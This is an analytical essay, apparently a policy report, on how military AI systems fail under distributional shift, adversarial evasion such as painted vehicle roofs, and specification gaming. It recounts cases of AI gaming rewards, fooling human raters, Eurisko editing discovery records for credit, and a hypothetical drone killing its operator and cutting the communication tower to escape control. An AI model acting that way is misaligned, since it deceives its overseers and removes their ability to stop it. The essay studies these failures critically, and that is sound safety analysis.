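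These are a reporter's figures from an interview, without a definition of the score or a separate number for snow. The team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for how well human analysts did the same job. Still, the direction of the change is clear, and the causes Manson describes are standard examples of distributional shift. The problem persists in an effort begun in 2023 to recognise Chinese ships. Its algorithm identified a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson reports that accuracy remains below what anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people now use the targeting platform that grew out of the project.

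A better-documented European test supports the general picture. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available object detectors on new military footage from France and Norway, some of it snowy. Only the project's partners had access to the footage, so no developer could have trained on it. The task seemed easy, since the detectors had to find people and vehicles but not tell a tank from a car. They were scored on average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that are not there. A detection counted if its box and the true box shared at least half of their combined area. The best detector scored 29.3. On a stricter version of the measure, none scored above 10 for small objects filmed from the air.

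Average precision is not a percentage of vehicles found, so these figures cannot be compared directly with Maven's. Some of the scores were low because human annotators included a tank's gun barrel in the box and the models left it out. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that a commander might not care about this difference, and that what counts as reasonable performance depends on the mission. They conclude that training on military data is still crucial. That is probably right, but they did not train any detector on such data, so they measured how badly civilian training transfers but not how much military training would add.

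Manufacturers report better results from the field. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* cites the president of Shield AI, an American company, as saying that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts. The figure comes from a company selling the product, and a hit rate depends on the warhead, the guidance and the choice of target as well as on recognition. Even so, a system can be useful in a war without being accurate everywhere.

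### What a clean test record proves

A cautious buyer might respond by testing more. Suppose a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per trial, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound for any large number n of clean trials is about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million clean ones. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

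The bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. If a system completes 300 desert trials without a failure and is then used where one image in ten contains snow, the desert trials put no limit on its failure rate in snow. That rate could be 100 per cent, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11 per cent. Another 3,000 desert trials would lower the first term but not the second.

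Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies this condition strictly to conventional programs too. Past and future inputs must have identical distributions, and a difference in a single input value can invalidate the conclusion. He describes software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a jammer to check, the software soon stopped working as intended. A failure-free record gathered while the signal was available would not have revealed the dependence. The calculation also assumes that observers notice every failure and that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Researchers no longer take the second assumption for granted with language models.

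Independent trials are harder to obtain than they seem. The European footage consists of 3,316 frames from 80 videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A perfect score on 3,316 independent images would give an upper bound of 0.09 per cent on the error rate. If each video counts as one trial, the bound is 3.7 per cent.

Systems that must almost never fail can take impractically long to test. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail on no more than one ten-hour mission in a billion. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure. They found an exception for slow systems that engineers can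 test quickly. Testing would take about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to test on each. Early-warning software does not fit this exception, because it checks its sensors continually. Engineers could replay recorded data at high speed, but the recordings would contain only past conditions.

Arnold and Toner told policymakers that checking a sample of decisions may show that a system behaves acceptably on average, but it cannot give confidence about extreme cases.

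### Glare over the Bering Strait

Very rare events bring a second difficulty, which would remain even if testers could measure the error rate exactly. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks, and a real missile launch occurs once in every ten million. Ten million checks then produce about 100 false alarms and one real launch. The system is right 99.999 per cent of the time, but only about 1 per cent of its alarms are genuine. For half its alarms to be genuine, its designers would have to reduce false alarms to one in ten million checks, and proving that they had done so would take about 30 million checks without a false alarm. The ratio is worse for nuclear attack, because every alarm so far has been false.

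A second sensor can help a great deal if it fails independently. If two independent sensors each give one false alarm in 100,000 checks, both will give a false alarm on the same check about once in ten billion checks. But if something in the atmosphere causes a false alarm in one camera, it will probably cause one in another camera looking at the same piece of sky, so the two error rates can't simply be multiplied.

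Arnold and Toner built one of their fictional accidents on this weakness. In "Phantom missile launches", the US military runs a missile-defence system called Global Eye, which scans gigabytes of data every second and can fire interceptors by itself when it detects a launch "with high certainty". Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait cause a glare on the horizon. The software mistakes the glare for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese early-warning radar detects them as they reach the stratosphere, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

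The requirement of high certainty does not protect anyone in this story, because a model computes its certainty with the same parameters that it uses for its answer, and training adjusted those parameters on data without that glare. Other causes have nothing to do with machine learning. The designers let the system fire without human approval, and the Chinese commanders could not tell an interceptor from an attack. If the system had needed approval to fire, the glare would have been another false alarm for a duty officer to investigate.

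That is roughly what happened in 1983, when a Soviet system reported five American missiles and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided to ignore the warning. Lawfare's *Time to Act* (2023) suggests that AI in early warning and targeting might make such close calls more common. Horowitz and Scharre cite the same history of false alarms in recommending caution, and add that people tend to trust automated warnings too much. Neither argument depends on the glare being a new kind of fault. The false missile track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 appeared in a system that did not use machine learning.

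### Partial remedies

Retraining on fresh data from the new place is the remedy with the best evidence, since Maven's scores in Ukraine recovered. But somebody has to collect that data after the war has started.

Data borrowed from elsewhere gives mixed results. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on drone footage of Chinese cities, the best detector's score rose from 18.7 to 25.8 on military footage from the air but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 on footage from the ground. Shaya tried a model whose developers had pretrained it on about 180,000 radar images, hoping it would learn what matters in radar. On the ordinary tests it matched a network pretrained on everyday photographs, but it relied more heavily on the background, and in new scenes it scored 16.8 per cent against the other network's 22.8. An earlier comparison ranked the two kinds of network in the opposite order, so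 the ranking depends on details of the training, but both did badly.

Synthetic data lets designers add conditions they have not been able to film. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) recreates artificial drone scenes in bad weather, changing nothing else. Snow lowered standard detectors' scores by 8 to 12 points, depending on how strictly the measure judged the position of the box around the drone. Most errors were missed drones, with few false detections, so such weather would be more likely to hide an attack than to cause a false alarm. These scenes help designers find weaknesses and can be used for training. However, they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate, and Shaya notes that simulated radar images still differ from real ones.

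Uncertainty estimates are meant to flag the cases a model is likely to get wrong, but they tend to get worse along with its answers. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyses methods that estimate a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs, and finds that they tend to overstate it when conditions shift. Its alternative measures how far the overall mix of outputs has moved from the mix of correct answers in training. The training mix is a better reference because the detector's mistakes cannot distort it, although the method will presumably work less well when the real mix of targets has also changed.

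Shaya's experiment on incomplete libraries illustrates the problem. An aircraft's radar views the ground at an angle below the horizontal, and the same vehicle looks different from different angles. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at two angles and on ten types at only one of them, then tested the ten at the angle missing from their training data. For comparison, Shaya trained other networks without any vehicles at the test angle.

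| Gap between training and test angle | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the other 30 had them | Missing vehicles given the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding data about some vehicles made the network worse at recognizing the others. Shaya suggests that the network learned to associate the look of the new angle with the vehicles it had seen from there. A user would see good results for the 30 familiar types, between 69 and 86 per cent, and no sign of a problem with the rest.

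Shaya proposes that the software compute how far the radar's angle, which is always known, lies from that of the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. This rule limits how the system is used and doesn't require a better model. The Pentagon's principles for AI take a similar approach. As the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* summarises them, the principle of reliability calls for officials to define a system's uses in advance, and to test and monitor it across those uses. Such limits work well for conditions that can be measured beforehand, such as angle, region or season, but they would not have caught the glare. They also depend on commanders respecting them under pressure, and the Army ran the Patriot battery at Dhahran for far longer than its designers had expected.

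### A familiar problem for test engineers

Defence writers adopted the concept of distributional shift almost unchanged and kept its name. Horowitz and Scharre write of "brittleness in the face of distributional shifts in data" without translating the phrase into military terms. Arnold and Toner define the term in a way that a machine-learning researcher would accept.

Distributional shift fitted into test engineering mainly because engineers' definition of reliability already included the stated conditions, and distributional shift occurs when those conditions no longer hold. Defence engineers were also familiar with the statistics. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence research laboratory, argued that engineers should estimate the failure probability of software where they can, but conceded that this is unlikely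 to be practical in every case. Ladkin's rule about identical distributions is effectively a rule about distributional shift, though it doesn't use the term. A military test organisation can also order the remedies, such as testing in more places, restricting use and keeping a person involved, without changing how it thinks about failure.

The older practice assumes that engineers can write down the conditions that matter. For a radar, they might list temperature, vibration and hours of running. Nobody had listed the ground around the vehicles in MSTAR, and inspecting the network would not easily have revealed that it mattered. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) warns that reviewing design and code may provide little evidence about whether a learned component is safe. Testers therefore have to discover the relevant conditions by experiment, as Shaya did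 by removing the vehicles.

That experiment also comes close to goal misgeneralization. The objective was correct, since the network was scored on naming the right vehicle. But in the training images, both the vehicle and the ground around it predicted the right name, and the network learned to use both. Classing this as a robustness failure does little harm when the system only labels images, because its accuracy drops when it is tested in a new scene, which reveals the fault.

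## When an enemy causes the failure

The network that learned to recognise vehicles partly from the ground around them lost accuracy when the ground changed. An opponent who knew this could change the ground on purpose. The weakness would be the same, but it is less clear that the resulting harm would be an accident.

### One list of causes

American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers enemy action and ordinary faults in one definition of failure. Its first version came from the working group that Scharre led. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its list of possible causes begins with human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications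 and coding errors. The same list includes enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (deceiving a sensor or receiver with false signals), decoys, other enemy actions and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

The 2012 list, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, was almost word for word the same, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new glossary repeats it. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called the revision the first major update since 2012, so the list stayed nearly the same through a decade in which machine learning changed a great deal. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In August the department's official list of directives still showed the January 2023 text.

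The definition depends on whether a system does what its own side intended, regardless of who caused the failure. The same is true of the unintended engagements that the directive aims to prevent. Even an event that an enemy planned in detail would be unintended in this sense.

For weapons, this definition is reasonable. Engineers measure reliability under stated conditions, and enemy interference is a normal condition for a weapon, as wind is for a bridge. The directive requires enough testing to give confidence that a system will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

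### Paint on the roofs

Only one of Arnold and Toner's twelve fictional accidents involves an enemy. The US Air Force uses Elendil, a program trained on annotated drone footage, to identify enemy vehicles faster and more accurately than human analysts can. Intelligence suggests that an insurgent leader is about to move to a new safe house. The insurgents have stolen a copy of the software from a contractor's server and used it to design graphics that Elendil reliably classifies as enemy or harmless. They paint the harmless graphics on the roofs of their own vehicles and the enemy graphics on several school buses in a poorly secured lot. The next morning, the leader's convoy leaves while the buses are on their rounds. Elendil raises alerts, and the analysts order strikes on several of the buses, killing 140 children while the convoy escapes.

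Arnold and Toner classify this as a robustness failure, since the painted roofs are inputs that make the system malfunction. The word "accident" fits less easily, because they open the brief by contrasting accidents with intentional misuse, such as an adversary attacking with swarms of drones. The insurgents plainly wanted Elendil to mistake the buses for enemy vehicles. But the Air Force was using Elendil, and it wanted to hit the convoy. The story counts as an accident only if what matters is what the system's user intended, which is also how the directive treats the question.

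Another of their stories has much the same mechanism but no enemy. A company trains its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face close to the windscreen, and its engineers demonstrate this by stepping in front of moving cars. When advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour appear on city buses, the taxis mistake the printed face for a pedestrian and stop short whenever they come near a bus, causing thousands of collisions. The taxis would have behaved the same way if a saboteur had put up the advertisements.

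### Taxonomies that separate the two

Computer-security specialists tend to ask first whether somebody caused a failure on purpose. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, calls a failure intentional when an active adversary subverts the system to cause misclassification, infer private training data or steal the underlying algorithm. It calls a failure unintentional when the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted both kinds in one catalogue because more than 200 papers on attacks had appeared in the previous two years, while other lists covered failures without an attacker.

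The phrase "formally correct" in their definition of unintentional failure fits some cases better than others. It suits the cleaning robot that covers its camera, because the robot's result is correct by the measure its designers chose, but it doesn't suit a taxi that mistakes a poster for a person. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which draws on the Microsoft taxonomy, lists reward hacking, side effects, distributional shift and "natural adversarial examples", meaning ordinary inputs that happen to fool a model, as unintentional failures. Sorting by intention therefore groups specification gaming with failures caused by conditions such as snow, although DeepMind's categories had kept them apart.

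*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only attacks, not flaws such as inaccuracy that cause failures without an adversary. It classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Under this taxonomy, the insurgents carried out an evasion attack, which manipulates the inputs to a finished model. Other main categories include poisoning, which corrupts the training data or the model itself.

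The table applies each scheme to the same three events.

| Event | Department of Defense | Arnold and Toner | *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents paint vehicles to mislead Elendil | Failure | Accident, under robustness | Intentional failure | Attack |
| A poster makes taxis brake | Would be a failure if the taxi were a weapon | Accident, under robustness | Unintentional failure | Outside the scope |
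| A robot covers its camera | Unclear, since the list has no matching cause | Accident, under specification | Unintentional failure | Outside the scope |

### Average error and worst-case error

Security researchers have a mathematical reason for treating attacks separately. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ). An attacker takes an input xᵢ and adds a change δ, chosen from a set Δ of changes that he is able to make, so as to make the loss on that input as large as possible. The worst-case error is the average of those maximum losses:

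(1/n) × Σ max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Researchers often let Δ contain every change that alters each pixel by at most a small amount ε. Because this includes making no change, the worst-case error can never be lower than the average error, and it can be far higher.

A very simple model illustrates the gap between random and deliberate changes. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports an enemy vehicle if the total is above zero. A typical image gives a total about 0.5 away from zero. If every pixel changes by 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range, in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.01, too little to matter. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the total the same way. The total then moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01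 = 1, enough to reverse the model's answer on a typical image. Deep networks are more complicated, but they can respond to small changes in roughly the same way, which is a common explanation of why they are easy to fool.

Good average accuracy gives no protection against an attacker, because an average counts each input according to how often it occurs, and the attacker's images practically never occur until he makes them. A tester could run the simple model on a million images with random noise and find no errors caused by the noise. The 3/n bound from clean trials also no longer applies, because an attacker picks inputs unlike those in the test.

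The worst-case formula is difficult to apply because somebody must decide what goes into Δ. The paint on the bus roofs was not a small change to each pixel. A model that resists every tiny change may still fail against a new paint scheme, and an enemy has no reason to keep changes within ε. The directive's phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" in effect describes Δ in words. If a test team had assumed that the insurgents would never obtain a copy of Elendil, it would have made Δ too small, and the system could have passed.

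Developers can train on the worst-case formula directly, by searching for harmful changes during training and correcting the model's answers to them. This often makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Vassilev and colleagues write that the field's main challenges include theoretical limits on this kind of robustness and trade-offs between desirable properties.

### What depends on the label

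If the Air Force calls the bus strikes an enemy attack, the insurgents get most of the blame. If it calls them a failure of its own system, investigators will ask why a contractor's server was easy to steal from, why nobody had tested the software against painted vehicles, and why analysts ordered the strikes. The directive favours the second approach. It makes the military departments responsible for designing AI that is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", and requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to use appropriate care. An enemy's involvement therefore doesn't excuse a failure if the designers should have expected the countermeasure.

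Lawyers could argue either way about whether the directive would apply to Elendil. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and Elendil only recommends targets to people. But the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes weapon systems that identify targets and cue them to operators. CSIS discusses treating such a software "kill chain" as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

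The label also affects how other governments react. The country where the children lived would see that an American strike killed them, and the strike may have destroyed the painted roofs that would explain why. In a letter to the secretary of defense a week after the June memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned that the United States could lose access, bases or overflight rights after a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident, and that this gives adversaries a reason to trigger one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. He asked whether the department had assessed the danger and how regularly it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He cited no case of an adversary causing such an incident, so the letter is evidence only of a plausible motive.

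Confusing a malfunction with an attack can be dangerous. In Arnold and Toner's missile-defence story, Chinese commanders mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate. Operators who instead mistake an attack for a malfunction may restart the system and leave it open to the same trick. People deciding which has happened might have little evidence, because in both cases they see a system giving wrong answers.

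Several offices would help repair Elendil. Under the directive, the department's chief digital and AI officer monitors cybersecurity for these systems, the military departments design the software and train its operators, and the director of operational test and evaluation judges whether testing took account of potential enemy action. If officials classed the strikes purely as a cyberattack, they might secure the server but not fix the recognition software. They might instead treat the strikes purely as a recognition error, retrain the software and leave the server open, in which case the insurgents could steal the new version too.

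### One category or two

That division of labour is a good argument for keeping one category. A weakness that can be a nuisance in peacetime and an opportunity for an enemy in war needs a single owner who cares about both. Accidents and attacks do the same damage, and many of the same remedies work against both, including removing the weakness altogether. Testing in more varied conditions, restricting where a system may be used, giving analysts time to check an alert and making the system easy to switch off would all have reduced the danger from both the taxi posters and the painted buses.

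The argument for two categories is that an enemy adapts. Suppose a recognition system has 100 separate weaknesses, and ordinary use triggers each of them once in 10,000 images, for an overall failure rate of about 1 per cent. If engineers fix 99 of them, ordinary failures fall to one in 10,000. But an enemy who discovers the last weakness can use it on every vehicle he has, so the repairs have only delayed him. Maven's accuracy in Ukraine began to recover after its contractors retrained the models on new images, because snow does not change in response to new software, whereas insurgents would respond by designing new graphics.

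Some remedies also work less well against an opponent. A second sensor helps less because an enemy who knows about both will try to deceive both at once. The shared accident record that Arnold and Toner propose would help prevent accidents, but a detailed record of what fools a military system would also help an enemy fool it. They partly anticipate this problem, since their proposal is modelled partly on the centres through which companies and government share intelligence on cyber threats, and they suggest confidentiality protections for commercially sensitive details.

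The argument for two categories seems stronger for testing. A test team that only samples likely conditions will miss attacks, however large its sample, so it needs people whose job is to look for the worst input. One definition causes few problems for recording harm and assigning responsibility, as long as nobody treats a low failure rate in ordinary use as evidence of safety against an enemy.

The directive comes close to this arrangement. It keeps one definition of failure but requires tests against adaptive adversaries, and tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms on new data. If the expected countermeasures change enough to take a modified weapon outside its earlier approval, senior officials must review it again, once before formal development and once before fielding. The same applies if the terrain or targets change substantially. Two rounds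 of high-level approval may be slow against an enemy who can repaint a truck overnight, although the deputy secretary can waive them when the military need is urgent. The June 2026 memorandum seeks to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Gallego worries that the safeguards will be among the barriers removed.

### Failures that need no enemy and no strange conditions

Misalignment can cause the same harm without an attacker or an unfamiliar battlefield. Suppose the Air Force had trained Elendil by rewarding it whenever an analyst approved one of its alerts. Elendil might then learn to flag vehicles that analysts approve quickly, such as a lone truck on a back road, whether or not there are enemies inside. Its approval rate would be high even if many of its alerts were wrong.

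A failure caused by a flawed score resembles an attack in that both can arise from a search. An attacker searches possible inputs for one that the model gets wrong. Training searches possible parameters for a high score, and it can find a flaw in the score without anyone intending harm. The two can also overlap, since an enemy who poisons the training data may cause a system to learn behaviour its designers never wanted.

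The official lists have no obvious place for the same failure without an enemy. The directive's causes of failure do not include a wrong objective. That list is open-ended, but whether the directive's definition of failure covers a system that performs as designed but not as intended depends on how one reads the "or" in "as intended or designed". The NIST taxonomy lists "misaligned outputs", but in its index of attacks on generative AI, under violations of a system's integrity. An investigator who checked Elendil for intruders, tampering and bad weather would find none. To find the fault, someone would have to compare the alerts that analysts approved with what was in the trucks.

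## Specification-gaming stories in defence and policy reports

Neither Arnold and Toner in 2021 nor CNAS in 2026 cited a military system that had gamed its objective. Defence and policy writers instead explain the problem with a few anecdotes, mostly about games and simulated robots. Writers drop details when they repeat these anecdotes, and some of those details affect how seriously a reader would take the problem.

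### The boat that never finished

In the best-known story, OpenAI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained a reinforcement-learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

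In Arnold and Toner's version the boat learns "to set itself on fire to earn points". The fire earned no points, and the score did not penalise it. Their wording suggests that somebody had chosen an absurd reward, when the researchers had accepted the game's own score, which looked like a sensible measure. CSET's specification brief is more accurate, with a boat that loops endlessly in a harbour and keeps catching fire. Neither brief mentions that the boat scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. That is probably the most useful detail for a test engineer, because anyone who looked only at the score would have rated the boat above the people.

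Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article, treat the targets as a case of reward shaping, which means paying an agent for steps along the way as well as for the final result. They note that shaping can change which behaviour scores best unless it is "potential-based". To see why, give every position s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and pay the agent Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the payments for a trip from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and back to s₀ add up to

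[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

A boat that went in circles would earn nothing under this rule. In CoastRunners every reappearing target paid again.

Clark and Amodei wrote that such behaviour contravenes "the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable". Defence writers who later classed specification gaming as a reliability problem could therefore have quoted the researchers who made the boat example famous.

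### The hand in front of the camera

Clark and Amodei suggested human feedback as one remedy. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, people watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. According to CSET, hundreds of these judgements were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In a grasping task, however, the agent learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, so that on a flat screen it appeared to be holding the object, and the raters approved.

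Krakovna and colleagues blame the feedback, which did not reflect what the designers wanted, and add that further feedback can correct the agent. The raters erred because the picture lacked information they needed, not because they were careless.

CNAS retold this story for national-security readers and concluded that the system had optimised for the appearance of grasping. It suggested that models that write analysis might likewise learn to look rigorous. It also pointed out that the agent had no concept of deception, a useful correction to Arnold and Toner, whose robot learns "to trick its human monitor". CSET's specification brief also cites Christiano's paper, but only for the backflip, as an example of a remedy. An official who read the brief would learn that human feedback can convey what people want, but not that the same paper contains one of the clearest cases of a system fooling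 the people giving the feedback. The brief does warn that none of its remedies is guaranteed to work.

### Tic-tac-toe on a board without edges

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs by copying them with random changes and keeping the ones that score best. In one account, students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program evolved to open with a move enormously far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

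CSET describes this accurately in half a sentence, then tells the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing rubbish to its handler. The dolphin hid its rubbish in a corner and tore off small pieces to hand in one at a time.

The program failed only if the class wanted to find out who played best. Crashing an enemy's computer can be a good way to win, so a military reader might not see the program's behaviour as a failure. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate undesirable tricks from welcome surprises, such as the 37th move with which DeepMind's program AlphaGo startled Go experts in 2016. Whether a trick is undesirable depends on what the designers wanted, which the score does not record.

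### The agent that went right

CNAS also describes an agent that learned to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end.

The coin agent's failure is goal misgeneralization, because its objective was correct. Its score falls once the coin moves, whereas the boat's score stayed high while it misbehaved. A tester who varies the levels will therefore see the fault in the score, and developers can correct it by training on the new levels, but neither step would help with the boat.

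CNAS explains this difference well but illustrates it with a doubtful example. It suggests that goal misgeneralization in national security might produce systems trained for tactical success "without regard for strategic stability". A system rewarded only for tactical success has an incomplete objective, which is a specification problem. The example would match the coin story only if the designers had also rewarded stability, but in training scenarios where winning always happened to preserve it.

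### Eurisko's fleet

The oldest military story dates from 1981. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb and could modify its own. He used it to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Metz's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* describes a tabletop game with paper pieces, in which each player spent an imaginary trillion-dollar budget on warships under rules that filled several volumes. According to Lenat's abstract, quoted in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*, Eurisko's fleet won all six rounds, making the program the top-ranked player in the United States.

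Accounts of the fleet differ. A 1984 article gives it 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. In a 2009 article, Lenat remembered an astronomical number of small boats with powerful weapons and no defence. Housman's 1982 draft of rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, supports the general picture of ugly fleets doing well. Housman wrote that the "Rocks", not the sleek "Star Destroyers", had won the first year's tournaments, and that some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result.

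Lenat wanted to win and did, so from his point of view this was not specification gaming. It would have been if a navy had used the tournament to decide what ships to build, because the rules were a poor model of war. Eurisko did game its objective in a less often retold case, when some of its rules of thumb edited the records of important discoveries so that they received the credit. Lenat had to make the core of the program unmodifiable.

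### The tanks and the weather

In the usual version of the tank story, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network makes no mistakes on photographs the researchers held back from training, but it fails on new ones. Someone notices that the original photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

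*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions going back to 1992, concludes that the tank incident probably never happened. The versions differ on whether it took place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and which set of photographs was the sunny one. None leads back to an original report. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of AI research, called it a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert dropped the word in a book published the same year.

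The rumour about a tank-detecting network probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk on such a network in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. He had remarked that the picture with tanks obviously came from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one. He did not say that anyone had checked. The talk may have concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. Their method appears to have removed overall brightness from the images, which would have made the supposed mistake of detecting weather instead of tanks very difficult. The Army then classified the final reports, so Kanal and Randall could not publish the results that might have ended the rumour.

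The essay recommends that people stop telling the story, partly because it suggests that networks fail in amusing ways that anyone can diagnose by comparing photographs. The story also makes unrepresentative data look like the main danger, whereas the essay presents wrong objectives as the greater concern. The essay's list of real cases includes a simulated bicycle from 1998, which rode in circles because its designers rewarded it for approaching a goal but did not penalise it for moving away.

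The essay probably understates the problem of misleading data. It argued that if the problem were serious, real examples should be plentiful. Shaya's radar experiment has since supplied a good one with actual military vehicles, which writers can now use instead of the tank legend. But the legend persists. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that Arnold and Toner cite as evidence that AI accidents are already happening, has an entry called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The documents filed under it include the essay itself, as *Report 422*, which argues that the event probably never took place.

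### The drone and its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test to a conference in London. The Irish Times (2023) reported it as a real exercise. In the story, an AI-controlled drone was assigned to destroy air defences and earned points for each threat it killed. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. Gizmodo reported that the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using to stop it.

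The Air Force denied the story almost at once. Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, quotes a spokesperson who called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He added, in a statement that Verdict printed, that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

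He was partly right. Suppose the drone meets N targets, gets one point for each that it destroys, and has an operator who forbids a fraction v of the strikes. If it obeys, it scores (1 − v)N. If it kills the operator first and loses c points for doing so, it scores N − c, which is higher whenever vN is greater than c. With 100 targets and a fifth of the strikes forbidden, a penalty of 10 points would not deter it, but a penalty of 50 would. Destroying the tower carries no penalty, so it raises the drone's score whenever any strikes are forbidden. The penalty for breaking the vase in Amodei and colleagues' example also covered only one kind of harm.

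But the outcome depends on rewarding the drone for strikes that its operator has forbidden. If it earns points only for approved strikes, it can earn no more after killing the operator. The simulator would also have to let the drone destroy the operator and the tower, and the drone would have to try attacking them often enough to learn that doing so raised its score. Hamilton said that the system "started realising" what stood in its way, which makes trial and error sound like insight. If only approved strikes are rewarded, the drone may instead learn to seek approval, as the imagined version of Elendil did when its reward came from analysts.

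### The chip factory

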